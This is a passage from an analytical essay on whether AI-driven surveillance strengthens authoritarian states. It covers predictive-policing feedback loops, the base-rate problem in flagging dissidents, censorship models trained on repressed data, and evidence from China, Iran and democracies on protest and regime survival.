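Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, demonstrated this with drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other parts of the city. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it sent patrols disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, even though surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When they then added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the program sent a patrol, to represent what the extra officers would find, the forecasts shifted even further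 towards the same places.

In a simple example, districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 incidents in A and 10 in B. Every day the police send their only patrol to the district with the higher count, and the patrol finds one incident wherever it goes.

| Days of patrol | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
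| 10 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| 365 | 376 | 10 | 97% |

The patrol never visits district B. After a year, district A appears to have almost 38 times as much crime as B, although the two are identical. The forecasts would look perfect to anyone who checked them against the police's own records, because every new recorded incident happened where the program predicted.

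Few departments would send every patrol to one place. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a milder rule, under which each district receives patrols in proportion to its recorded crime. They represented the record as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district and one ball for each incident. Every day the police draw a ball, visit the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Let *n* be the number of balls for a district and *r* the chance that a visit there uncovers a crime. The probability that the next recorded crime is in A is then:

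*n*_A *r*_A / (*n*_A *r*_A + *n*_B *r*_B)

The formula contains *n* because districts with more recorded crime get more visits. The record therefore reflects past patrols as well as crime.

If the two districts have equal crime, the share of patrols going to A settles at a value that depends on the starting record and on luck. With a starting record of 11 and 10, that share ends up between about 42% and 63% about two-thirds of the time. This is much less extreme than the result in the table, but the police still never learn that the districts have equal crime. If one district has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give an example in which a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other.

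In that example, if the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and the police keep every record, the model's average path reaches a 90 to 10 split only after more than 300 billion recorded crimes. Real programs discard old data, which speeds this up because the more balanced records from earlier years no longer affect the forecasts. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that lost 1% of its balls a day, using estimates of drug use in the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime. One part should have received 57% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

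### The correction and the developers' replies

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the data the program receives. The police keep each incident that a patrol discovers in district A with a probability equal to district B's share of the patrols, and vice versa. Suppose 90 patrols go to A and ten to B, and each patrol finds one incident. The police keep a tenth of the 90 incidents and nine-tenths of the ten, which leaves nine from each district and correctly shows that they have equal crime. When the researchers applied this correction to a simulation of PredPol, its forecasts fluctuated around the right split.

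The correction would not help the police in the table, because they never visit B. They would discard everything they found in A and learn nothing about B. To find out that a forecast is wrong, a department has to send some patrols to places the program does not recommend. Similarly, if the Border Patrol judges its system only by the cars it stops, it will never learn how many smugglers with ordinary driving patterns it missed.

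PredPol's developers addressed the problem differently, by using crimes that victims report. The company told Mic that it did not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Brantingham and colleagues argue that with such data, any loop would lead patrols towards places where residents were already calling for help.

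Victim reports weaken the loop a great deal. If they count for half of the record, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives the first Oakland district about 60% of the patrols instead of the correct 57%. This assumes that reports match the true level of crime, but victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in the United States in 2022, and some groups report more often than others.

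Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were also a version of the police's crime reports. But drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so these reports mostly show where officers have been looking. Both sides may be right about the crimes they studied. The difference matters for a police state because political offences, such as holding a banned meeting, are more like drug crime than burglary. Police record them mainly because an officer or informer was looking for them.

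Brantingham and colleagues also tested for racial bias in the Los Angeles trial. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the program's maps and days with the analysts'. Arrests inside the program's boxes were about twice as high, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. This suggests that the program was no more biased than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves. The trial provides little evidence about feedback, because the program's days and the analysts' days were mixed at random and added to the same crime records, so any distortion that built up would have affected both sets of maps.

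There is little evidence of a complete loop in a real police department. The Markup found that PredPol's forecasts had disproportionately targeted poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods across 38 jurisdictions. But in the 11 that supplied arrest data, arrests in the forecast areas were no more common on days with a forecast than on other days. A loop also cannot form if officers ignore the forecasts. In Plainfield, officers entered only 129 of 23,760 forecast boxes during the relevant shift, and the department said they did so by coincidence.

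### From fixed patrols to a fixed regime

Police attention can stay fixed on the same places even without a feedback loop. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 62% of the program's boxes were still in the same places a month later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. People who live in such a place can face years of stops and searches. A police chief can end this by sending some patrols elsewhere or by counting crimes per hour of patrol, and a city council can cancel the contract. In a police state, fewer people can do this, because no court or newspaper is free to compare the records with what happened.

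Even there, the loop would entrench the pattern of policing, not necessarily the government. The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) that AI policing could help keep rulers in power, for example by replacing officers who might refuse orders. That does not depend on a feedback loop, and a loop could even work against the ruler. A security service that looked for enemies only where it had found them before would keep adding to its files on known dissidents and could miss a plot among officers it had never watched.

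## Whether a state can identify opponents before they act

To stop a protest before it starts, a government has to identify the people who would join before they have done anything. Existing records are a poor guide because many protesters have never been in trouble with the police. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no government can reliably identify such people in advance across a whole population, however good its AI becomes.

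### The calibration dilemma

If software scored every resident on how likely they were to organise against the government, the police would have to choose a threshold. As with face matching, a lower threshold would catch more real opponents but flag more innocent people. Here, harassing those innocent people would also turn some of them against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

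The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Take a million people, of whom 100 are real threats, and a test that is right 99% of the time about threats and innocents alike. It flags 99 of the threats. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999 innocents. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is:

P(threat | flag) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the population who are threats, *s* is the share of threats the test flags, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. With *p* = 0.0001, *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, just under 1% of the people flagged are threats, so about 101 of every 102 are innocent.

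If the software can trigger punishment by itself, it punishes thousands of innocent people, but if officers have to check each alert, the alerts pile up and the government loses much of the speed it paid for. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026), describes human review in surveillance systems that China exports. According to leaked material analysed by the research group InterSecLab, the software flags suspicious users or traffic, and analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity.

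Anastasopoulos and Lian's main evidence is China's handling of Covid-19. Health apps gave each resident a green, yellow or red code, and the wrong colour could keep a person from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. Some people went into quarantine because of errors they had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, when customers of rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to a protest over their frozen savings, local officials reportedly turned their codes red. That October, banners attacking the country's leadership appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to ban. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of Covid controls since the pandemic began, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash"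 for this pattern, in which the state tightens control until people revolt, then abruptly loosens it.

The episode supports their argument less than it first seems to. The codes were meant to estimate exposure to a virus, not disloyalty. In Henan, officials deliberately used the software against people they had already identified, so the software made no mistake. Much of the anger in November was about lockdowns, which could confine whole neighbourhoods regardless of their residents' codes.

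The White Paper protests are better evidence that the state has trouble predicting dissent. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the movement against lockdowns had grown for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance. The government had every reason to know that people were angry, but it did not stop them from gathering.

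### What better AI could change

Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons why better AI would not remove the dilemma: real threats will always be rare, people will change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials will distort the data. They treat the first as a matter of arithmetic that more computing power cannot change.

But the arithmetic depends on the error rate, which better AI can lower. Suppose the police run a second test, as good as the first, on the 10,098 people the first one flagged. If the two tests' errors are fully independent, the second will flag about 98 threats and 100 innocent people, so roughly half of those flagged will be real threats, up from one in 102. A third independent test would leave about 97 threats and one innocent person.

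A better test also gives the state better thresholds to choose from. The table compares two tests on the assumption that the scores of threats and innocents follow bell curves of equal width. One test separates the curves well enough to classify 99% of each group correctly, and the other 90%.

| Threats caught, out of 100 | Innocents flagged by the 99% test | Innocents flagged by the 90% test |
|---|---|---|
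| 50 | about 2 | about 5,200 |
| 90 | about 370 | about 100,000 |
| 99 | about 10,000 | about 406,000 |

Real scores seldom follow such neat curves, and the smallest numbers in the table are the least reliable. But a government with the better test could accept missing ten opponents in a hundred and flag about 370 innocent people per million, a trade-off it could probably tolerate.

Real errors are rarely independent. A test based on movements and a test based on calls might both flag a courier as an organiser, because her job requires her to carry two phones, visit 40 addresses a day and call many strangers. Developers may also train both tests on the same police files and so build the same mistakes into each. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 innocent people stay on the list, instead of the 100 expected if the errors were independent. If it repeats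 only a tenth, about 1,000 remain.

Different tests also miss the same threats. An organiser who leaves her phone at home and writes nothing online may escape all of them, because they all rely on traces she hasn't left.

A more independent check would use a different kind of evidence, such as an interview or an informer's report. With half-hour interviews, 100 officers could question everyone the first test flagged in a little over six working days. A large police force could spare the officers for that, if half an hour were enough to tell an organiser from a courier.

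Some errors would remain even with perfect records. A person may decide to join a protest on the day, after seeing a video or hearing that friends are going, and a test run a month earlier could not detect that intention. Gun violence is much more regular than protest, yet Chicago's forecasts of it were mostly wrong about the people with the highest scores.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's other two reasons hold up better. People avoid certain words or movements once they learn that the police look for them, so a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes less accurate. Officials also have reason to hide incidents if their careers depend on stability, or to exaggerate them if they have been told to be vigilant. Automation bypasses some of these officials, as Weber argued about cameras and Molly Roberts told Truex, but it helps much less with the reports and arrest records that officials write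 themselves.

### The authoritarian data problem

Repression can also spoil the data that AI needs. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem and tests it on censorship.

A company usually trains a censorship model on posts labelled as acceptable or sensitive, and the model learns which words and phrases separate the two. Once people expect punishment, they stop writing sensitive posts or switch to puns and coded language, which leaves few clear examples for training. In a crisis people start to say what they think, and the model has to classify sentences unlike those in its training data.

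The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes Yang's experiment from an early draft. Yang collected 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network like Twitter, and scored them with a real sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. He found that the AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased, and that accuracy fell more during political crises.

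Training on more posts from the censored platform barely improved accuracy. This makes sense, because a phrase that nobody dares to write won't appear in 10 million posts or in 100 million. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly, because people there discussed similar subjects without the same censorship. A government can therefore use posts written freely abroad to help it suppress speech at home.

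Law is less convinced that foreign data solves the problem. People on Weibo use slang and coded references that rarely appear on Western platforms, and he cites research in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Both accounts can be true if Twitter posts correct only part of the bias.

Yang's experiment concerns posts, and a model that recognises a sensitive post may still be unable to tell which of its readers will protest. But a security service that wants to predict action has a similar data problem. Its examples of opponents come mainly from people it has caught, and its data labels those who avoided detection as loyal citizens, so its software learns to recognise careless opponents.

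### Whether language models get round it

The experiment used a model trained on labelled posts. Current language models can follow written instructions with few or no examples. AI News describes leaked instructions that tell a model to flag content about politics, social life or the military as a top priority. The instructions cover police abuse, labour disputes and rural poverty, and also the historical analogies and idioms that people use to criticise the government indirectly. An older classifier would have needed many labelled examples to recognise such criticism.

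Language models also learn from text from many countries before anyone gives them a task, so they start with some of what Yang had to add from Twitter. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, a 2025 study from New York University, gives modest support to the idea that this general training helps. It compared ways of predicting which Weibo posts the censors would remove. After some extra training on the task, BERT, a small pre-trained language model from 2018, did better than four simpler statistical models.

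The general training also carries political bias. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained models on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The models linked words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives depending on the source. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia about 1.3 million, so developers who want Chinese text have far more of the approved kind. Four American models show a similar effect. In an audit of 37 countries reported by Fortune (2026), they tended to describe governments with less press freedom more favourably when researchers asked in the country's main language than in English.

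A model with this bias may still be an effective censor. Like a loyal official, it can describe a government in flattering terms and still recognise an attack on it.

Outright refusals could cause the police more trouble. Jennifer Pan told Truex that DeepSeek deleted a whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall once Mao Zedong came up, and Roberts found that it would not answer some questions about Chinese legal documents. A surveillance system built on such a model could fail on the subjects it is supposed to monitor. But Pan notes that the deletion happens in the app and that anyone can modify Chinese models whose weights are public, so a police bureau could presumably do so too.

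Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells, and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human reviewers. The system was best at sorting information and building profiles of large numbers of users.

Language models probably weaken Yang's result for censorship. They can recognise familiar complaints in new wording, and when a new symbol such as the blank sheet appears, an operator can add a line to the instructions instead of collecting thousands of labelled posts. This shortens the time a new form of protest can go uncensored, though a protest may need only a day or two. The problem remains for prediction, because no model can read complaints that people keep to themselves.

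### When a government accepts false alarms

The calibration dilemma matters less if the government does not mind punishing innocent people. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives to avoid missing a real threat, and that this led to mass internment.

By a rough calculation, detaining everyone flagged by the first test can make sense for a government. In the example of a million people, it would detain 99 threats and 9,999 innocent people. That is worthwhile for the government if missing a threat would harm it more than about 101 times as much as detaining an innocent person. A ruler who fears losing power, and perhaps his life, may well think it would.

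The backlash a government risks by detaining an innocent person also depends on how many others it detains and who they are. Pan argues that most people will not oppose surveillance if all they notice is less street crime. She attributes the 2022 backlash to lockdowns that disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might provoke less backlash and so make the system stronger. Better AI could thus help a government find more of its opponents while giving everyone else less reason to join them.

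Xinjiang is the clearest case of a government accepting prediction errors. Police there had to follow a regional program, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, even when it was wrong. Carrozza and colleagues describe the wider system around it as a combination of biometric data, phone tracking and AI-based risk scores. The system targeted the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, whom the authorities interned in huge numbers.

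The internments do not show that the platform could identify opponents, because the police cannot see what detainees would have done if left free and so never learn how many were harmless. Accuracy also matters less in mass detention, since a government willing to detain a large share of the population has little need for a forecast. With the weaker test in the table, catching 99 threats in 100 would require flagging two-fifths of the population.

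The case shows that a state can carry out preventive repression with a poor test for identifying future opponents, at least against a minority whose treatment most of the country does not experience. Doing the same to the majority would be far riskier, because it would require vastly more guards and give most families a grievance of their own, as the lockdowns did.

### Known and unknown opponents

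Most of these difficulties are smaller when the police already know whom to watch. Roberts describes a shift in China towards collecting data on people with a history of dissent, following their movements and stopping them when they seem about to act. Pan points out that the authorities did this with older methods long before generative AI.

Suppose the police have a list of 1,000 known dissidents, 100 of whom are planning something. The same 99% test now flags 99 of the planners and nine of the other 900, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags are real threats. That share is higher because the base rate has risen from one in 10,000 to one in ten, not because the software has improved.

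Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for confirming the identity of someone whose picture is already on file, or for finding a suspect after an event. In 2019, for example, Moscow's metro surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone. They regard searching millions of ordinary people for unknown opponents as a different kind of problem.

The line between the two groups can move, though. The user profiles that Cao and colleagues describe could bring people to the police's attention through small signs gathered over years, even if no single post gave them away. But if the police expand their list to 100,000 people and it still contains only 100 real threats, the test again flags mostly innocent people, 999 of them along with 99 of the threats.

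Tracking known opponents can still badly damage a movement, because experienced organisers are hard to replace. It helps much less against a crowd without leaders. The police could track down people who had held up blank paper in November 2022, but stopping them beforehand would have meant identifying many people who had probably never protested before.

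## Whether surveillance stops protest

Even if a government cannot predict who will join a protest, it may deter people who expect its cameras to identify them afterwards. Whether this works depends partly on how many people dislike the government and partly on what each of them expects the others to do, because a protest that would be dangerous for five people may be fairly safe for half a million.

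### How a crowd forms

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this problem with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a protest before that person will. One person has a threshold of 0 and will go out alone. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first person brings out the second, those two bring out the third, and this continues until all 100 are marching.

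Suppose the police now put up cameras, everyone becomes a little more cautious, and every threshold rises by one. Nobody is willing to go first, so the street stays empty, although these people dislike the government as much as before.

| Change to the original crowd | People who march |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Police arrest the person with a threshold of 0 | 0 |
| Police arrest the person with a threshold of 50 | 50 |
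| Every threshold rises by one | 0 |
| Every threshold rises by one, but one outsider marches regardless | 100, plus the outsider |

A small increase in fear can therefore prevent a large protest, but a chance event can still set it off. The outsider might be a mourner at a funeral who isn't thinking about politics. If every threshold rises by ten, it takes ten such people to start the protest. In this example, surveillance makes protests rarer but not smaller. Real thresholds are less evenly spaced, and people can only guess how many others are out, so real crowds often stop growing partway.

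Cameras raise people's thresholds for joining a protest mainly by weakening the protection a crowd gives. If the police can arrest 100 people on the day, each marcher's risk of arrest is 10% in a crowd of 1,000 and 0.1% in a crowd of 100,000. With face recognition, the police can keep identifying marchers from the footage for weeks afterwards. They still need officers to make arrests, but a computer can impose penalties such as fines or travel bans.

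The economist Timur Kuran added in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that people who fear punishment hide what they think, so nobody knows where the thresholds lie. A country can look calm to its neighbours, its citizens and its ruler even when one small incident would start a revolution. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken after their government had fallen. Only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

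Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, points out that fear creates two kinds of ignorance in a dictatorship. Citizens do not know how many others share their views, and the ruler does not know which citizens are committed opponents. With software that reads messages and follows movements, the ruler might be able to identify these opponents while citizens remain as isolated as before. But Yang's work on censorship suggests that this surveillance stops informing the ruler once people no longer write what they think.

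### Face recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

*AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), not the censorship study of the same name by Cao, Li and Yue, is the most detailed test of whether AI reduces unrest. It combines two sets of data on China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. The first is 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. The second is 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies awarded to face-recognition companies, out of about three million government contracts issued between 2013 and 2019. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

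Police bought more face recognition after unrest. If a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of it in the next. This makes it misleading to simply compare unrest in places with more and less AI, because the places with the most AI would tend to be prone to unrest even if the AI worked well.

Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China on a given day, local weather helps determine whether there is any in a particular prefecture too. A storm may keep people indoors, for example, or make it harder for the police to deploy. An algorithm selected the combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then checked whether equally favourable conditions produced less unrest in prefectures whose police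 had already bought more AI. In simplified form, their main estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × *W* − 0.23 × *W* × *A* + other factors

Here *W* measures how favourable conditions are to unrest, and *A* is the amount of police AI the prefecture had bought by the previous quarter, both in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with average *A*, a one standard deviation increase in *W* raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. If *A* is one standard deviation above average, the same increase in *W* raises unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less.

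The estimate is imprecise. With all the economic controls included, the reduction is 28%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 54% based on the standard error. Face recognition bought together with high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather on unrest by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which fits the evidence that police can make little use of footage until software can search it. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no significant difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

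Police departments also hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for ordinary commercial customers, and the contracts also made firms more likely to start exporting. This could entrench a government, because the AI it buys to control unrest helps pay for better AI that it can buy later.

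The main weakness of the study is that GDELT counts news reports. If police who buy AI also become better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if people protested as often as before. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, that results are similar for more and less sensitive events, and that Radio Free Asia's reports give very similar totals. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could explain part of it.

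Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Demanding unpaid wages from a builder is also very different from trying to remove the Communist Party. Differences in how much AI police forces had were not random, and forces that bought it may have changed their tactics in other ways at the same time.

Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI, at least not yet. Their data end in 2020, two years before the White Paper protests broke out in several heavily monitored cities.

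### Arrests in place of public services

A ruler who doesn't know who is likely to start a protest has to keep the whole population reasonably content, for example by spending more on welfare and schools. If he does know, he can arrest those people instead, which is much cheaper. Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would lead to more arrests and less spending on everyone else. In Granovetter's crowd, the arrests would remove the people with the lowest thresholds and leave the others.

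Xu tested the prediction on the Golden Shield Project, which gave Chinese police linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished it later. Counties in the early group later spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the other counties, depending on the statistical method.

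The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Afterwards, pilot counties averaged about 0.1 more political arrests a year than they would otherwise have had. That is a large increase, about three-quarters of the average for all counties, which was 0.13. The arrests come from a database kept by a US congressional commission, which must miss many cases. Because Xu compares changes within the same counties over time, these gaps matter less, unless the cameras also changed how many arrests became known abroad.

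Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties that had completed the first phase early. In the camera pilot counties, the number of hospital beds was 2.4% lower than expected from the trend elsewhere, and the grain harvest was almost 5% lower. Xu attributes this to local officials no longer needing to spend as much to win goodwill. Another possible explanation is that pilot counties were urbanizing faster, which would reduce farming with or without cameras. Faster urbanization doesn't explain the spending as easily. The shortfall in public services was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so officials were not simply moving funds from one budget to the other.

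By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political arrests than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have caught most active dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. The first would be a lasting success for the government, while the second would leave it as badly informed as the rulers Kuran described. In both cases the rest of the population receives fewer public services than it would have without the cameras, so it has somewhat more reason to join a protest that someone else starts.

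### How long the fear lasts

Whether cameras keep thresholds high depends on what people learn from living with them. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2026) compared two pilot surveillance projects in China with national social surveys from about the same time. New surveillance made people significantly more likely to comply with the authorities in everyday life, but the effect then shrank, and adding more surveillance did not restore it. Chen and Zhan argue that people got used to being watched and revised their estimates of the risk of punishment.

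Obeying everyday rules is different from staying away from a protest. Someone who has learned that jaywalking in front of a camera goes unpunished may still believe that the camera will identify demonstrators. But the finding suggests that equipment alone cannot keep people afraid. A government has to keep punishing people often enough for others to notice, which takes effort and creates grievances.

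People may also object less to a camera than to a human spy. Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance. Learning about either digital or in-person surveillance made them less willing to take part in politics, but learning about digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in one another and in the regime. If this holds outside universities, a modern police state could deter people as the Stasi did while causing less resentment.

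Part of that advantage may depend on people not thinking much about the surveillance. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a survey experiment combined with 50 interviews in China, found that people who learned more about digital control felt only slightly more negative emotion but far less positive emotion. Survey experiments by Zhan and Chen (2025) similarly suggest that the public may resist surveillance it finds too intrusive. Governments therefore have to publicize their surveillance if they want it to frighten people, even though they have to keep quiet about it to stay popular.

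### Chilling effects in democracies

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or assembly because someone may be watching. The best evidence from democracies concerns what people read and write. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the law scholar Jonathon Penney compared the readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Readership had been rising before the disclosures, but then it dropped by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and continued to decline.

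In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. People searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get someone into trouble with the American government. In both studies people avoided something legal, and almost none of them can have been in real danger. Marthews and Tucker cannot rule out that other events reduced interest in terrorism that summer, but they partly address this by comparing sensitive terms with harmless ones.

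In an experiment for *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 Americans an invented Facebook post about air strikes on the Islamic State and reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made people less willing to comment on or share the post if they thought most Americans disagreed with them, but not if they believed they were in the majority. This resembles the threshold model, since surveillance mattered most to people who expected little support.

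There is much less evidence about whether surveillance keeps people from going out to protest. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, more than a third of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from an event if the police used live face recognition there. But people often don't do what they say they will in surveys. In the summer of 2020, six American federal agencies used face recognition on images from the unrest after a police officer murdered George Floyd. Polling estimates suggest that between 15 and 26 million people still joined the protests. The cameras may have kept some others at home, but not enough to prevent what may have been the largest protests in the country's history. Americans had courts to protect them, so the same cameras would probably cause more fear in a police state.

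### Iran's cameras and the uprising of 2026

Iran has tried to use surveillance against a visible form of protest, in which women uncover their hair in public despite a law requiring them to cover it. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old from the Kurdish minority, died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. The protests that followed lasted for months, and UN investigators later estimated that as many as 551 protesters died.

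In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves and text them warnings. Officers and approved members of the public could also use an app called Nazer to report the licence plate of a car carrying an uncovered woman. The system then texted the car's owner, and the police could impound the car if it happened again. Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025) reported that the UN's fact-finding mission considered such measures part of a concerted effort to crush dissent. The mission called the involvement of private citizens "state-sponsored vigilantism", according to Khan in Business Standard.

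This is close to the automated punishment that could remove the safety of a crowd, because a computer can send a million text messages as easily as one. But it did not restore obedience. Many women in Tehran and other cities kept going out with their hair uncovered, and in December 2024 the government shelved a new law with much heavier penalties. In October 2025, UN News (2025) summarised reports that the authorities had closed businesses for serving uncovered women and that the morality police were patrolling the streets again. The renewed patrols suggest that the cameras had not worked.

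Kuran's theory suggests one reason. Opponents of a government usually cannot see how many people agree with them, but every woman who appears in public with her hair uncovered shows others that she has stopped complying. Each woman also stands out less as more of them do this. Cameras could record this behaviour without preventing other women from seeing it.

On 28 December 2025 new protests began over Iran's failing economy and spread across the country within days. The security forces shot large numbers of people. According to *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026), by the non-governmental group Iran Human Rights, the government published its first official total, 3,117 dead, on 21 January. The group had by then documented at least 3,428 killings and believed the real number was considerably higher. The authorities had cut off the internet about two weeks earlier, which made the death tolls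 hard to check.

Later counts are higher. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January, including 5,858 protesters, and was investigating another 17,091. The agency had also recorded 42,324 arrests. According to the bulletin, estimates made by mid-January ranged from roughly 12,000 to 20,000 deaths. The confirmed counts are minimums and the estimates are based on weaker evidence, so the true number remains disputed. In September 2026 the UN mission concluded that security forces had killed people on a massive scale in every province, including at least 221 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). By then Iran had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests.

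Years of cameras, informer apps and arrests had therefore not stopped people from protesting. The case is strong evidence against the claim that surveillance at Iran's level can prevent an uprising, but weaker evidence against the third premise in general. Iran had built much of its system to monitor headscarves and cars, and its coverage was far less complete than China's. An economic crisis can also make people angry enough to accept risks that would have deterred them a year earlier. Nobody can know how many smaller protests the cameras had prevented since 2022.

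A government that shuts down the internet to stop people from organising also loses the messages and locations that its surveillance software would analyse. Iran's leaders did this in January 2026, evidently because they thought communication among protesters was a greater danger than losing that data. Fear of identification had not driven protesters off the streets, and the leaders survived the uprising by using armed force.

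### Fewer protests, but not clearly longer-lived regimes

Evidence from many countries shows the same gap between deterring protests and protecting a regime. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) uses experts' yearly ratings of how much each dictatorship monitored, censored or shut down the internet and social media between 2001 and 2017. It combines six ratings into one index and examines what happened when a regime's score rose. The index does not measure AI and combines surveillance with censorship, so the study tests the effects of digital control as a whole.

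A one-point increase, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year by four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%. The number of protests, a second measure, fell by roughly 6% to 10%. In Cambodia, for example, after a disputed election in 2013, the government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online. The country had 36 protests in 2014 and one in 2017, though the government had also used violence against protesters.

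When governments increased digital control, torture and political killings tended to increase as well. Frantz and colleagues think that better information helps the security services identify whom to attack. This agrees with Xu's finding on political arrests in China, and it suggests that a digital police state may have fewer protests than an older one without being less violent.

The results for regime survival are much weaker. Dictatorships with a score one point higher were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. If this were a real effect of digital control, and the risk stayed constant, it would lengthen the median life of a regime from about 18 years to about 29. But the result was not statistically significant under other standard methods. It may also arise because governments in secure control of a country can control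 its internet more easily. When Frantz and colleagues compared the same regime over time, which removes fixed differences between countries, the effect was close to zero.

A rough calculation shows why a reduction in protests could have so little visible effect on regime collapse. Protests brought down about 23% of the dictatorships that fell in this period. Suppose a one-point increase in digital repression prevents one protest in ten, and each remaining protest is as likely as before to bring down the regime. The yearly risk of collapse then falls from 3.7% to about 3.6%, and the median regime lasts roughly five months longer. The data contain only 41 collapses, which is far too few to detect a change that small, and they cannot rule out a larger effect.

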